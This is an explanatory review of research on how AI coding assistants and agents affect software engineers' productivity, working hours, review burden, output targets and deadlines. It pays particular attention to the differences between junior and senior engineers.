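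*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate at the low end. The study trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the public Python code of 200,000 developers. A developer who went from no AI to having it write 30% of her functions made only 2.4% more commits a quarter. The data end in 2024, before agents spread, and the classifier's mistakes probably make the estimate too low. Among US GitHub users, newcomers used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced for 28%. Daniotti and colleagues note that this would narrow the gap between juniors and seniors, other things being equal. But the 2.4% is an average over all developers, and a beginner may gain less from each AI-written function than an expert does.

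### Who gains when an agent writes the code?

Code completion fills gaps in an engineer's knowledge, and a beginner has more gaps. A beginner using an agent has to split up a task that is too big and judge whether the result is right, and engineers learn to do both largely through experience.

In an invented example, a ticket takes a junior engineer eight hours by hand and a senior engineer four. With an AI agent, each spends half an hour describing the task. The senior then takes an hour to check the result, while the junior takes four and a half because she has to understand how the code works before she can tell whether it is correct.

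| | By hand | With an agent | Hours saved | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 8 hours | 5 hours | 3 | 1.6 |
| Senior | 4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The junior saves more hours but falls further behind the senior. The senior used to finish two tickets in the time the junior took to finish one, and now finishes more than three. This result depends almost entirely on how long each takes to check the code. If the junior could also check it in an hour, the two would be equally fast, and it would be true that beginners gain most.

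Some engineers think that having to check AI output holds juniors back. One engineer surveyed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues said agents especially suit senior developers, who can break work into small pieces and review the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. Baolin and Harvey quote a Google engineer who felt that using AI in an unfamiliar area was sometimes "the blind leading the blind". Senior engineers can have the same problem in a new field, so knowledge of the particular system probably matters as well as years in the job.

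However, counts of finished work suggest the opposite. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and that juniors and senior managers gained more. Engineers in their first year at Microsoft had especially large gains, although some may have sped up anyway as they settled in. Juniors' odds of trying Copilot's agent were 13% to 14% lower than those of mid-level engineers.

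Demirer and colleagues likewise found that agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. This is weaker evidence about juniors, because a GitHub account with little activity may belong to a senior engineer who contributes at weekends. The same increase is also a larger percentage for people who start with fewer commits, so going from one commit a week to two is a rise of 100%.

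None of these counts includes the reviewer's time. In the invented example, a junior who skipped her four and a half hours of checking would look faster than the senior, but a colleague would have to catch her mistakes in review, or customers would find them later. The Microsoft data are good evidence that juniors get more pull requests merged with agents. To show that juniors also gain more than seniors, a study would have to subtract the time other people spend on their code.

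### From faster coding to finished software

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to deliver a feature, and deciding what to build, review, testing and release take the other 70%. If AI doubles coding speed and the other work takes as long as before, coding falls to 15% of the original total, so the feature takes 15% less time to deliver. An engineer can therefore be right that she codes twice as fast even if her manager sees features arrive only slightly sooner.

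In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast, the total time falls to (1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k* of what it was, a formula known in computer science as Amdahl's law. Even if AI cut coding time to nothing, total time here would fall by only 30%, which would let the same team deliver 43% more in the same hours. Speeding up coding alone therefore can't double the team's output. Any extra time spent on review would make the saving smaller.

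The GitHub data show the same kind of loss on the way from code to product. Demirer and colleagues measured the change at several stages, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted a tool:

| What they counted | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | +10% | +20% |

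AI tends to write long-winded code, so counting lines exaggerates the gain. But the gain also shrinks from commits to releases, where wordiness matters much less. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to extra code being a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that value, code and human effort have to grow almost in step, so more code without more review adds little. If the elasticity were above 1, a team could make up for a shortage of reviewers by producing more code. The estimate comes from a highly simplified model fitted to the results for code completion, so the exact value is less reliable than the pattern.

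Company records suggest that code review comes under strain. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a firm that tracks engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

Customers may be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that more new applications have appeared in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

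The share of work that AI speeds up isn't fixed at the 30% in the worked case, though. Agents raised the number of pull requests by much more than Demirer and colleagues' model predicted for tools that only write code, which suggests that agents also help at later stages. If AI doubled the speed of 60% of the work, total time would fall by 30%.

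## Do the saved hours become free time?

Most people who save time with AI spend it on other work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations, including software development. About 85% of those who used AI chatbots put the time they saved into other tasks. About 30% put some of it back into the task AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure (the answers overlap).

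This doesn't by itself make the week longer. An engineer who used to spend Friday writing tests may now spend it reviewing code and go home at the same time as before. But she may also run several tasks at once, work through lunch or carry on in the evening. The best records of working hours show no change, although a large study of time diaries does find one. The evidence that working hours have become more crowded is more consistent, but it comes from observation and surveys rather than experiments.

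### Eight months inside one technology company

The main evidence for the intensification view comes from Ranganathan and Ye, who studied a US technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025. Ye was regularly on site, sitting in on meetings and watching how people organised their days. She also held more than 40 interviews across departments, asking what people now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before AI. According to ITPro's *AI isn’t making work easier, it’s intensifying it*, the company offered AI subscriptions to all staff but did not require anyone to use them.

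Product managers began writing code and researchers took on engineering tasks, and many found this broader work empowering. Engineers then had to review what these colleagues had "vibe coded", meaning produced by describing the result to an AI. This added to the engineers' workload, so even an engineer who never used AI could have ended up with more to do.

Work also spread into people's breaks. Ye told Counts that people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea came to them. Each prompt takes only a moment, but people lose some of the natural stopping points in their day.

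People also kept more tasks going at once. In a *Harvard Business Review* passage quoted on Willison's weblog, Ranganathan and Ye describe workers who wrote code by hand while AI generated another version, ran several agents side by side, or revived tasks they had long put off. These workers had to keep switching their attention and checking output. Willison recognised this from his own programming. He often runs two or three projects in parallel, and after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

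Ye was most surprised by how differently people described using AI in the moment and in retrospect. While they were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and new abilities. When they looked back, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. An engineer might therefore sound more positive in a survey about her last task than in one about her last six months.

The study covers a single company and has no comparison group. If the company was growing quickly or short of staff in 2025, its employees might have become busier even without AI. Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as in progress. They didn't establish how many hours anyone gained or lost. They wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day", which ITPro reported as longer hours. But an engineer who leaves the office an hour early and sends a prompt at nine in the evening has worked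 across more of the day without working longer in total.

Ye advises employers to build in short pauses before major decisions, let non-urgent AI output arrive in batches, and protect time for colleagues to talk. The advice comes from observation, and she and Ranganathan have not reported a trial of it.

### Longer hours in US time diaries

The main statistical evidence that hours have risen comes from *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the American Time Use Survey, in which government interviewers ask people to account for the previous day in 15-minute blocks. The main sample has 124,385 respondents from 2004 to 2023. Each person appears only once, so the study compares occupations over time rather than following individuals.

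Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure to generative AI and compared 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, with 2022. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. The increase in work is about 11% of the average respondent's 35.2 hours. Hours did not rise in occupations where people already worked 45 hours or more.

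The researchers also looked at the whole period from 2004, using AI patents to measure exposure to earlier forms of AI. Over that period, the same increase in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that after they allowed for fixed differences between occupations. People mostly gave up time spent relaxing, socialising and travelling, and spent about as long as before in front of screens.

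This is only indirect evidence about software engineers. The main sample leaves out the technology sector because Jiang and colleagues wanted to study industries that use AI rather than invent it, so it includes programmers at banks but not at software companies. The study also measures exposure to AI rather than use of it, and its data end in 2023, before engineers had agents that could take on a whole ticket.

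### Why a faster worker might work longer

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a standard economic model of an employer who can't observe effort directly. The employer sees only output, *X*, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and pays the worker

**pay = α + β*X***

where α is a fixed sum and β is the share of output that goes to the worker. Four other quantities matter:

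- *p* is productivity, the output that one unit of effort produces on average.
- *c* measures how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. An effort of *e* costs the worker ½*ce*².
- *r* is the worker's dislike of risk.
- σ² is the variance of the luck in output, so it is high when output says little about effort.

The worker gains β*p* in pay from one more unit of effort, and that unit costs her *c* times the effort she is already making. She stops where the two are equal, so

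**effort = β*p* ÷ *c***

A higher β makes her work harder, but it also makes her pay depend more on luck, and the employer has to compensate her for that. The share that balances the two is

**β = *p*² ÷ (*p*² + *rc*σ²)**

Suppose that *r*, *c* and σ² all equal 1 at first.

| | β | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI (*p* = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI raises productivity by a quarter (*p* = 1.25) | 0.61 | 0.76 |
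| AI halves the noise in measured output (σ² = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the worker is 25% more productive and puts in about 52% more effort. An hour of her work is now worth more, so both she and her employer have a reason to want more of it. In the third row, AI has made her no more productive, but it lets the employer judge her work more accurately and tie more of her pay to it. (The appendix by Jiang and colleagues prints a simpler formula for β that leaves out *p*. It gives an effort of 0.63 in the second row, so the direction is the same but the rise is smaller.)

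The researchers found some support for the monitoring effect. After the move to remote work in 2020, weekly hours in jobs that people could do from home rose by about 2.2 more where exposure to AI surveillance was high than where it was low. Self-employed people, who have no employer to watch them, showed no such rise.

Most junior engineers earn a salary, so for them β has to stand for the effect of output on bonuses, promotion and job security. The model also assumes that AI makes the worker's own effort more valuable. If an agent does most of a junior's tickets and her contribution matters less, *p* falls and so does the effort the employer wants to pay for. The simple version leaves out the possibility that a better-off worker will want more free time. Jiang and colleagues add this in an extended version, in which workers with good outside offers can take part of the gain as leisure.

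### A trial and payroll records

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, meetings and documents that is separate from GitHub Copilot. The trial covered 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024, and half of the workers received the tool for six months.

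Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, and by an estimated 3.6 hours for regular users, who used it in at least half the weeks. Time spent on email outside working hours also fell, by 0.3 hours a week on average and by 0.8 hours for regular users, who would otherwise have spent about 2.2 hours on it. Time in meetings and in Word did not change significantly.

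This is the best experimental evidence that AI can free up some of people's evenings. But the logs cover only Microsoft's office programs, so they don't show whether people stopped work earlier. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of what Dillon and colleagues call concentration time, meaning blocks of at least half an hour without email during the working day, but they could have spent those hours on anything.

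The median participant also had only one close colleague with the tool. The intensification view holds that people expect more once everyone around them is faster, and these teams had not yet reached that point. Dillon and colleagues report that individual habits changed but shared ones, such as meetings, did not. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

Humlum and Vestergaard have better data on total hours. They linked their survey to official Danish records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared people who took up chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The two groups' hours and earnings did not diverge. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, or 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The researchers found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains in productivity.

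An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) estimated that users saved 3% of their work time on average. If they had taken all of that time off, their recorded hours would have fallen by 3%, a drop the study was precise enough to detect. However, official records are likely to miss informal changes. If an engineer on a fixed salary answers an agent's prompts at ten at night, or works less in the afternoon because the agent finished early, her recorded hours may stay the same.

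A rise of 11% in the US is hard to reconcile with an upper limit of 2% in Denmark. Diaries record unpaid evening work that a register can miss, and Danish and American workplaces differ. But the American estimate is also surprisingly large for 2023. Dillon and colleagues cite a survey in which only 24% of US workers used generative AI at work by August 2024. If half the people in highly exposed jobs used it in 2023 and nobody in less exposed jobs did, each user would have had to work an extra 7.5 hours a week, almost a full working day, to produce an average gap of 3.75 hours.

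Part of the rise is therefore probably due to something else that changed in the exposed occupations between 2022 and 2023. The Danish study is the better guide to the effect of chatbots because it measures actual use and follows the same people over time. Its data end before coding agents spread, so it can't show what happened to engineers' hours in 2025 and 2026.

### Time saved and time moved

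Engineers report large time savings from AI. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by JetBrains, a programming software company, in which nearly nine in ten developers said AI saved them at least an hour a week and one in five said it saved eight hours or more. But the paper also cites studies of working time in which active coding took up only about 11% to 16% of the week, or 4.4 to 6.4 hours out of 40. Developers who report saving eight hours must either be saving much of that time on other work, such as reading and debugging code, or be overestimating the gain.

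Saving this much time doesn't necessarily make the job feel lighter. ITPro reports that Atlassian, which also makes software for engineering teams, found that some developers who saved ten hours a week were still overworked because their organisations were inefficient.

Some of the time that engineers think they have saved has only moved. An engineer may write less but read more, put off a problem until after release, or leave it for a colleague to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out the cost for someone who trusts AI too much. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, and suppose the engineer believes that the AI makes errors *m* times less often than it really does. She then checks for κ ln *m* minutes less than she should. The errors she misses cost κ(*m* − 1) minutes on average, so the net loss is

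**κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)**

If errors take 20 minutes to find and she underestimates their frequency by half (*m* = 2), she saves 14 minutes of checking and causes 20 minutes of trouble. If she underestimates it by a factor of four, she saves 28 minutes and causes 60 minutes of trouble. She looks faster in both cases, particularly if a colleague deals with the trouble.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, measured some of the time that AI use takes from colleagues. Of the 299 employees who answered the question, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had produced, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's figure for hours saved doesn't subtract this time, because it covers only the respondent's own tool. If one engineer's agent saves him two hours but takes up 1.6 hours of a colleague's time, the team saves 24 minutes.

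Heavier AI use was also associated with more changes that engineers had to withdraw after release, Google's DORA team told Scientific American for its article *AI was supposed to save coders time*. The team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025.

### Task switching and evening work

Computer logs provide a partial check on what Ranganathan and Ye saw. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 152 million actions by 800 developers in JetBrains programming tools between October 2022 and October 2024. Half the developers had used the company's AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half never had.

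| Change per month, on average | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Switches back to the programming window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Over two years, the changes in the last row add up to about 150 more switches a month for AI users and 180 fewer for non-users. Most developers seem not to notice a change. Sergeyuk and colleagues separately surveyed 62 developers who used AI. Of these, 53% said they switched between tasks as often as before, 26% said more often and 21% said less often.

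The logs are consistent with a more fragmented day, but AI users also typed more, so they may have switched windows more because they were programming more. A switch can mean an interruption or a quick look at a web page. The "non-users" had not used the JetBrains assistant, but they may well have used ChatGPT or Copilot. Sergeyuk and colleagues don't treat their results as proof that AI caused the differences.

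Logs of when people work have similar problems. Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams, studied more than 500 developers in 2025. Scientific American reports that engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests and that commits outside normal hours rose by 19.6%. Based on interviews, Lauren Peate, who runs the company, believes employers' expectations are part of the reason, but the report doesn't establish that AI caused either change. Multitudes also has a commercial interest in the subject.

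Even taken at face value, the figures don't show that work shifted into the evening. Commits outside normal hours rose by less than merged pull requests did, so if total commits grew as fast as merged pull requests, the share made outside normal hours fell slightly (1.196 ÷ 1.272 ≈ 0.94). At the company that aimed to double output, He and colleagues did find a larger share of activity outside normal hours, 11% compared with 7%, but they warn that extra pull requests leave extra timestamps and so exaggerate any change in hours.

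Public code provides weak evidence in the same direction. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that commits containing AI-written code were slightly more likely than others to fall outside working hours, but less likely to fall in the 30 days before a release, so deadline pressure probably doesn't explain the off-hours commits. Many people also publish code as an evening hobby, with or without AI.

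### Strain and burnout

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. The engineers consistently felt more productive with AI, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. But their experience of the work got worse, especially their ability to concentrate without interruption and the mental effort tasks required.

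Vella and Blincoe suggest that the saved time goes into what they call supervisory engineering work, meaning directing the AI, judging its output and correcting its mistakes. This could make each hour more tiring even when engineers produce more, because they no longer have easy typing between difficult decisions. But all the participants used AI, so the study can't show how engineers without it would have felt over the same six months.

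Other surveys had less negative findings on mental effort. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 31% of technical staff who used agents said agents had increased their cognitive load, but 51% said agents had reduced it. That survey covers only one company, but it is more recent than Vella and Blincoe's, so better tools may explain some of the difference. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) questioned 44 software practitioners at nine organisations. The practitioners reported saving time but spending new effort on giving the AI context and checking its output, and the researchers could not determine whether total mental workload had risen or fallen.

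Burnout is a broader complaint and harder to trace to AI. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that burnout was rising among developers, along with distrust of how AI may affect their jobs. An engineer exhausted from supervising four agents and one who lies awake because her company has announced layoffs could both appear in such a survey as burnt out. Fewer parallel tasks would help the first engineer but do little for the second.

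Higher expectations add to the strain for some people. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a multi-country survey, about 80% of generative AI users said it had made them more productive, and about 30% said their employers or colleagues now expected more of them.

### Where juniors may differ

Few of these studies separate juniors from seniors. The main results from the Berkeley study, the Microsoft trial and the Danish records of hours describe all staff together, as do the Multitudes figures. The JetBrains logs identify devices but not their users' experience, and only nine of the 62 developers in the accompanying survey had five years' experience or less.

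Jiang and colleagues found that, within an occupation, greater exposure to AI went with a larger rise in hours for younger workers than for older ones, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Younger people work fewer hours to begin with, so they have more room to add some. The result also covers the whole economy outside the technology sector, so it is at most a hint about junior engineers.

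A 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, co-authored by Manuel Hoffmann, found that open-source developers with AI moved time from managing projects to writing code, according to Scientific American. Vella and Blincoe's review of the research reports that this shift was strongest among less experienced developers. This suggests that some of them use the time AI saves to write more code, even when no manager asks for it. But open-source developers largely choose their own tasks, so junior employees might respond differently.

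Bargaining power may matter more than age. Jiang and colleagues used the number of vacancies per worker to measure how hard employers found it to keep staff in different places and occupations. In the three quarters of cases where keeping staff was easier, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on their measure of how far AI complements a job was associated with about two more hours of work a week. In the quarter where it was hardest, the estimated increase was 2.9 hours smaller, enough to cancel it out. If the pattern holds in software, juniors are unlikely to get much of the saved time back while few firms are hiring.

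## Do employers answer faster work with shorter deadlines and higher targets?

Many employers expect more output from engineers who have AI, and some have set numerical targets. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year. The company reached that goal in ten months, mostly without people working extra days. There is much less evidence on deadlines. Engineers in several surveys and interviews say that managers now want work sooner, but there seems to be no representative data on software deadlines over time, so nobody knows how much shorter they have become.

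### A target of twice as many pull requests

The company sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025 its CTO emailed the several hundred people in research and development and asked them to use AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months. The CTO planned to measure progress by the number of merged pull requests (code changes added to the product) per engineer per month. The company later gave He and colleagues its records but took no part in the analysis.

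Between the first four months of 2025 and April 2026, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. By the CTO's measure, which counts only merged pull requests but includes months when an engineer produced nothing, it rose by a factor of 2.31. The 246 developers who were active in both periods increased their output just as much, so staff changes don't explain the rise.

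He and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise came from AI. They used the logs of Claude Code and Cursor, an AI code editor, to date each developer's first use, and compared her output after that month with her output before it. According to the logs, 451 developers in the main sample used AI at some point and 113 never did. This is a difference-in-differences design, and the comparison group is colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same month. The model is

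**log(pull requests) = developer + month + β × AI + δ × log(1 + lines)**

Here *developer* is the developer's usual level of output, and *month* is whatever raised or lowered everyone's output that month. *AI* equals 1 in months when she uses the tools and 0 otherwise, and *lines* is the number of AI-written lines she has accumulated by the end of the previous month.

The estimate of β is 0.11, so a developer's output rises about 12% when she starts using AI (e^0.11 ≈ 1.12). The estimate of δ is 0.025, so output rises roughly another 1.7% each time her total of AI-written lines doubles. At April 2026 usage levels, the two effects together make output 46% higher than it would have been without AI.

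The growth in output with use is less certain than the initial jump. A productive developer accumulates AI-written lines faster, so high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it. The same problem affects the comparison between the heaviest users, who roughly tripled their output, and the lightest, who gained nothing. Methods that compare new users only with people who hadn't yet started gave average effects that were smaller and not clearly different from zero.

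Even a gain of 46% leaves much of the doubling unexplained. Dividing the total increase of 2.09 times by 1.46 leaves a further rise of 43%, which happened in early 2026 among all developers at once, including those with no logged AI use. Automated code reviewers and AI tools outside the logs may have contributed. About a third of the developers with no logged use had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. People may also have worked harder as the June 2026 deadline approached, but the study can't separate that from the other causes.

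The email itself had little immediate effect on output. In one version of the model, output across the company was about 10% higher after June 2025, and in another, which allowed for accumulated AI use, it was no higher. The target may still have raised output indirectly, since it set off the wave in which most developers took up Claude Code. But without a similar company that set no target, nobody can tell how much of the extra output the target caused.

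Adopting AI raised output by 27% among engineers below senior level, 42% among seniors and 39% among staff engineers, the next grade up. The differences between grades could be due to chance. The age of the code mattered more. Developers gained 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, a gain not clearly different from zero. A junior engineer maintaining an old program would find it hard to meet a target based on the company average.

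### Extra hours and extra timestamps

A company can also reach an output target if its people work longer hours. He and colleagues checked for this by looking at when developers opened pull requests, saved code or wrote reviews. They counted activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from the developer's typical time of day in 2024.

| Average per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
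|---|---|---|
| Days with any recorded activity, per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days with activity, per month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Share of activity off-hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |

In the model, AI use at April 2026 levels was associated with 13% more active days and 59% more pull requests per active day, which multiply to a gain of about 80% in total pull requests. On a log scale, the extra days account for about a fifth of that gain. The other four fifths come from higher output per active day, which would include any effect of longer working days. The time between a developer's first and last recorded action of the day lengthened by only about 40 minutes.

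Extra timestamps inflate even these figures. An engineer who spends a day in meetings and reading code may leave no timestamps. If AI helps her also finish a small change that afternoon, the day counts as "active" even though she worked the same hours.

The gap between first and last action grows for a similar reason. Suppose an engineer works eight hours and leaves four timestamps at random moments. On average, the first and last are 4.8 hours apart. With five timestamps they are 5.3 hours apart, so her day seems half an hour longer even though she still worked eight hours.

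The off-hours share would have stayed at 7% if people had simply done more at all times of day. Agents that save code overnight don't explain the increase either, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they counted only opened pull requests and written reviews, which agents there don't author. Some of the increase is probably extra evening and weekend work, though some developers may have moved to a later schedule since 2024, which would also count as off-hours work. The average developer was active on 0.59 weekend days a month, or about one every seven weeks, compared with one every three and a half months before.

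### What a count of pull requests leaves out

A measure usually gets worse once it becomes a target, which is known as Goodhart's law. The number of pull requests is a rough guide to how much an engineer gets done, as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once her manager tracks the number, she can raise it by splitting one change into four, choosing easy tickets or putting off a colleague who needs help.

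He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. At April 2026 usage, developers also produced 2.1 times as many new features and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, so the extra work wasn't mostly routine upkeep. But AI tends to write longer code, and the researchers had no records of which features customers used or whether the bugs were in recent AI-written code. The checks are good evidence against crude gaming of the target, but they don't show that the company got twice as much useful software.

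The count also left out the work of reviewers. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, which is why the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.
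- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Pull requests with a written human review also became slower. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak in 2025 and fell to about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered mostly because more code skipped written human review.

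Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat as a share of all pull requests, so there was no visible drop in quality by that measure. But because the number of pull requests had grown, each developer made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before. Counting reverts also leaves out problems that engineers patch later or never notice, such as code that has become harder to change.

### What other employers ask for

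Employers can also claim the saved time without setting a numerical output target like this one. He and colleagues quote Shopify, the online shopping company, as calling effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. According to the CNBC headline they cite, Shopify's chief executive also told staff to prove that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people. If a team's work grows and it can't hire, each member has to do more, even though the rule sets no deadline. Coinbase went further and dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

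According to a headline in TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), Meta's chief technology officer wants employees to use gains from AI to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb".

Other employers set targets for AI use itself. *AI's impact on software engineers in 2026* (Gergely, 2026) describes companies that want staff to use AI for 50%, 80% or 100% of certain tasks. The article analyses more than 900 responses from subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter. Goodhart's law applies to usage targets too, since an engineer can increase her usage without producing anything. People in the industry call this "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of text, by which suppliers measure AI use.

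Employers often adopt these policies before seeing their own results. Gergely's respondents mention fear of falling behind competitors and worry about investors' reactions. Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reports in *Engineering in the Age of AI* that 67% of its survey respondents predicted AI would raise speed and productivity by at least 25% in 2026. Bain's *The rise of the AI development life cycle* reports that 63% of companies already see higher output per engineer, although efficiency gains are mostly small.

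Measured productivity gains are usually far below a doubling. LeadDev's *AI productivity gains are closer to 10% than 10x* (2026) reports that AI adoption rose by 65% while the median number of completed pull requests rose by 8%. If a manager plans for 25% more output and the tools raise output by only 8%, the team has to work about 16% longer to meet the plan (1.25 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.16), or about 46 hours a week instead of 40.

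Output can appear to rise or fall depending on how it is measured. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes CircleCI's analysis of 28 million runs of its automated build-and-test service. The number of runs rose by 59%, but the median team's output on the main branch, the shared version of its product, fell by 7%. A manager who looked only at activity would see a reason to raise the target even though the team was finishing less work.

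### From one fast result to an earlier date

A manager can set an unrealistic deadline by seeing AI finish one ticket quickly and using that time to estimate the next. In a hypothetical example, every ticket took five days before AI. With AI, half take two days and the other half take six, because the engineer loses a day to failed attempts and then does the work by hand. The average falls to four days, a saving of a fifth. But if the manager has just seen a two-day ticket and allows two days for each of the next ten, she will schedule 20 working days for work that takes 40 on average.

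It is easy to leave checking out of an estimate, because a feature can look finished in a demonstration before anyone has read the code. Harness, which sells tools for software teams, surveyed 700 engineering professionals. CIO Dive (2026) reports that 81% of the engineering leaders surveyed said much of the time saved on coding now goes into reviewing AI's work. Most leaders know about the extra checking, but Harness found that measures of output don't include it.

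Managers also have to allow time for learning. At the company with the doubling target, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI. The CTO gave them a year to reach the target. Doubling their output immediately would have required 1.79 times their old hours (2 ÷ 1.12), or about 71 hours a week instead of 40.

Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, describe what can happen when managers don't allow this time. They interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that promotes AI heavily. The developers made up 27 pairs. The two in each pair had the same team, job and seniority, but one used GitHub Copilot often and the other seldom. Five of the nine researchers work for Microsoft, and the others were interns or visitors there at the time.

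Many of the developers said managers expected more because the tools were available, and this often meant tighter deadlines. One expected that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools made people faster. Under tight deadlines, developers went back to methods they already knew and put off learning to use AI well, so they didn't get the speed their managers expected. Miller and colleagues call this the productivity pressure paradox.

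Deadlines can't fully explain why some developers used AI less, since the two members of each pair had the same manager and one still used AI often. One developer set aside a full day to explore the tool, while a teammate tried only uses that others had already tested. Some teams also had official learning days. The interviews show that pressure can stop people from learning, but the researchers deliberately didn't count how many developers it affected. Only four of the 54 developers held the most junior grade.

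### What engineers say about deadlines

The largest survey on the subject is HackerRank's *67 Percent of Developers Say AI Has Increased Pressure to Deliver Faster* (2025), which covered more than 13,000 developers in 102 countries, according to CIO Dive. HackerRank sells tools for testing and hiring programmers. The survey dates from early 2025, before most engineers had agents that could finish a ticket. It measured how much pressure people felt, which can rise because of a manager's new deadline, a faster colleague or news of layoffs.

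*Technostress in the Age of AI* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on where the pressure comes from. The university researchers analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, 75 of whom had five years' experience or less. They recruited 102 through Prolific, an online platform for finding survey participants, 16 at one South American company, and three through their own contacts.

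One respondent said their bosses now assumed everything would go faster, so "they're giving me more work to do in less time". Another said management wanted features much sooner "because 'we have AI now'". A third felt pressure to produce more and had too little time to learn new concepts in depth.

The researchers grouped 28 of the 121 people (23%) under a theme that combines faster work, higher expectations and fewer chances to develop technically. Not all 28 necessarily had shorter deadlines, because the theme includes other complaints. The researchers also asked people to describe times when AI had caused difficulty or pressure, which encourages negative answers. Even so, 13 people reported no difficult experience with AI, and some of them said it made their work easier.

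Gergely found similar complaints among newsletter readers, including unrealistic expectations from the business side and managers who treat AI gains as the new baseline. The article doesn't say how many respondents reported either. The survey form, *TPE AI survey 2026* (Gergely and Elin, 2026), invited readers to take part and left most questions optional, so people with strong opinions probably wrote more.

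A few employers have slowed down. One respondent's company, with more than 10,000 staff, withdrew some of its AI tools after expensive failures in live systems. A senior manager elsewhere admitted that AI had brought more bugs but thought the extra speed was worth it for now.

In a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 49% of respondents said AI's main effect on their approach to engineering talent was that they were training existing engineers to use it. Only 18% chose higher productivity expectations. This doesn't contradict HackerRank's result, because respondents could choose only one main effect, and managers who chose training may also expect more from their teams.

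None of these sources compares actual deadlines before and after AI. That comparison would require the promised and actual delivery dates of similar tasks at many companies. Firms keep much of this information in their ticketing systems, but He and colleagues didn't have access to it at the company they studied. Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues argue in *At What Cost?* (2026) that AI can lead people to assume developers will deliver sooner or handle more projects at once, but they note that few studies measure burnout, stress or work-life balance in AI-assisted development.

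### Ninety-hour weeks at AI companies

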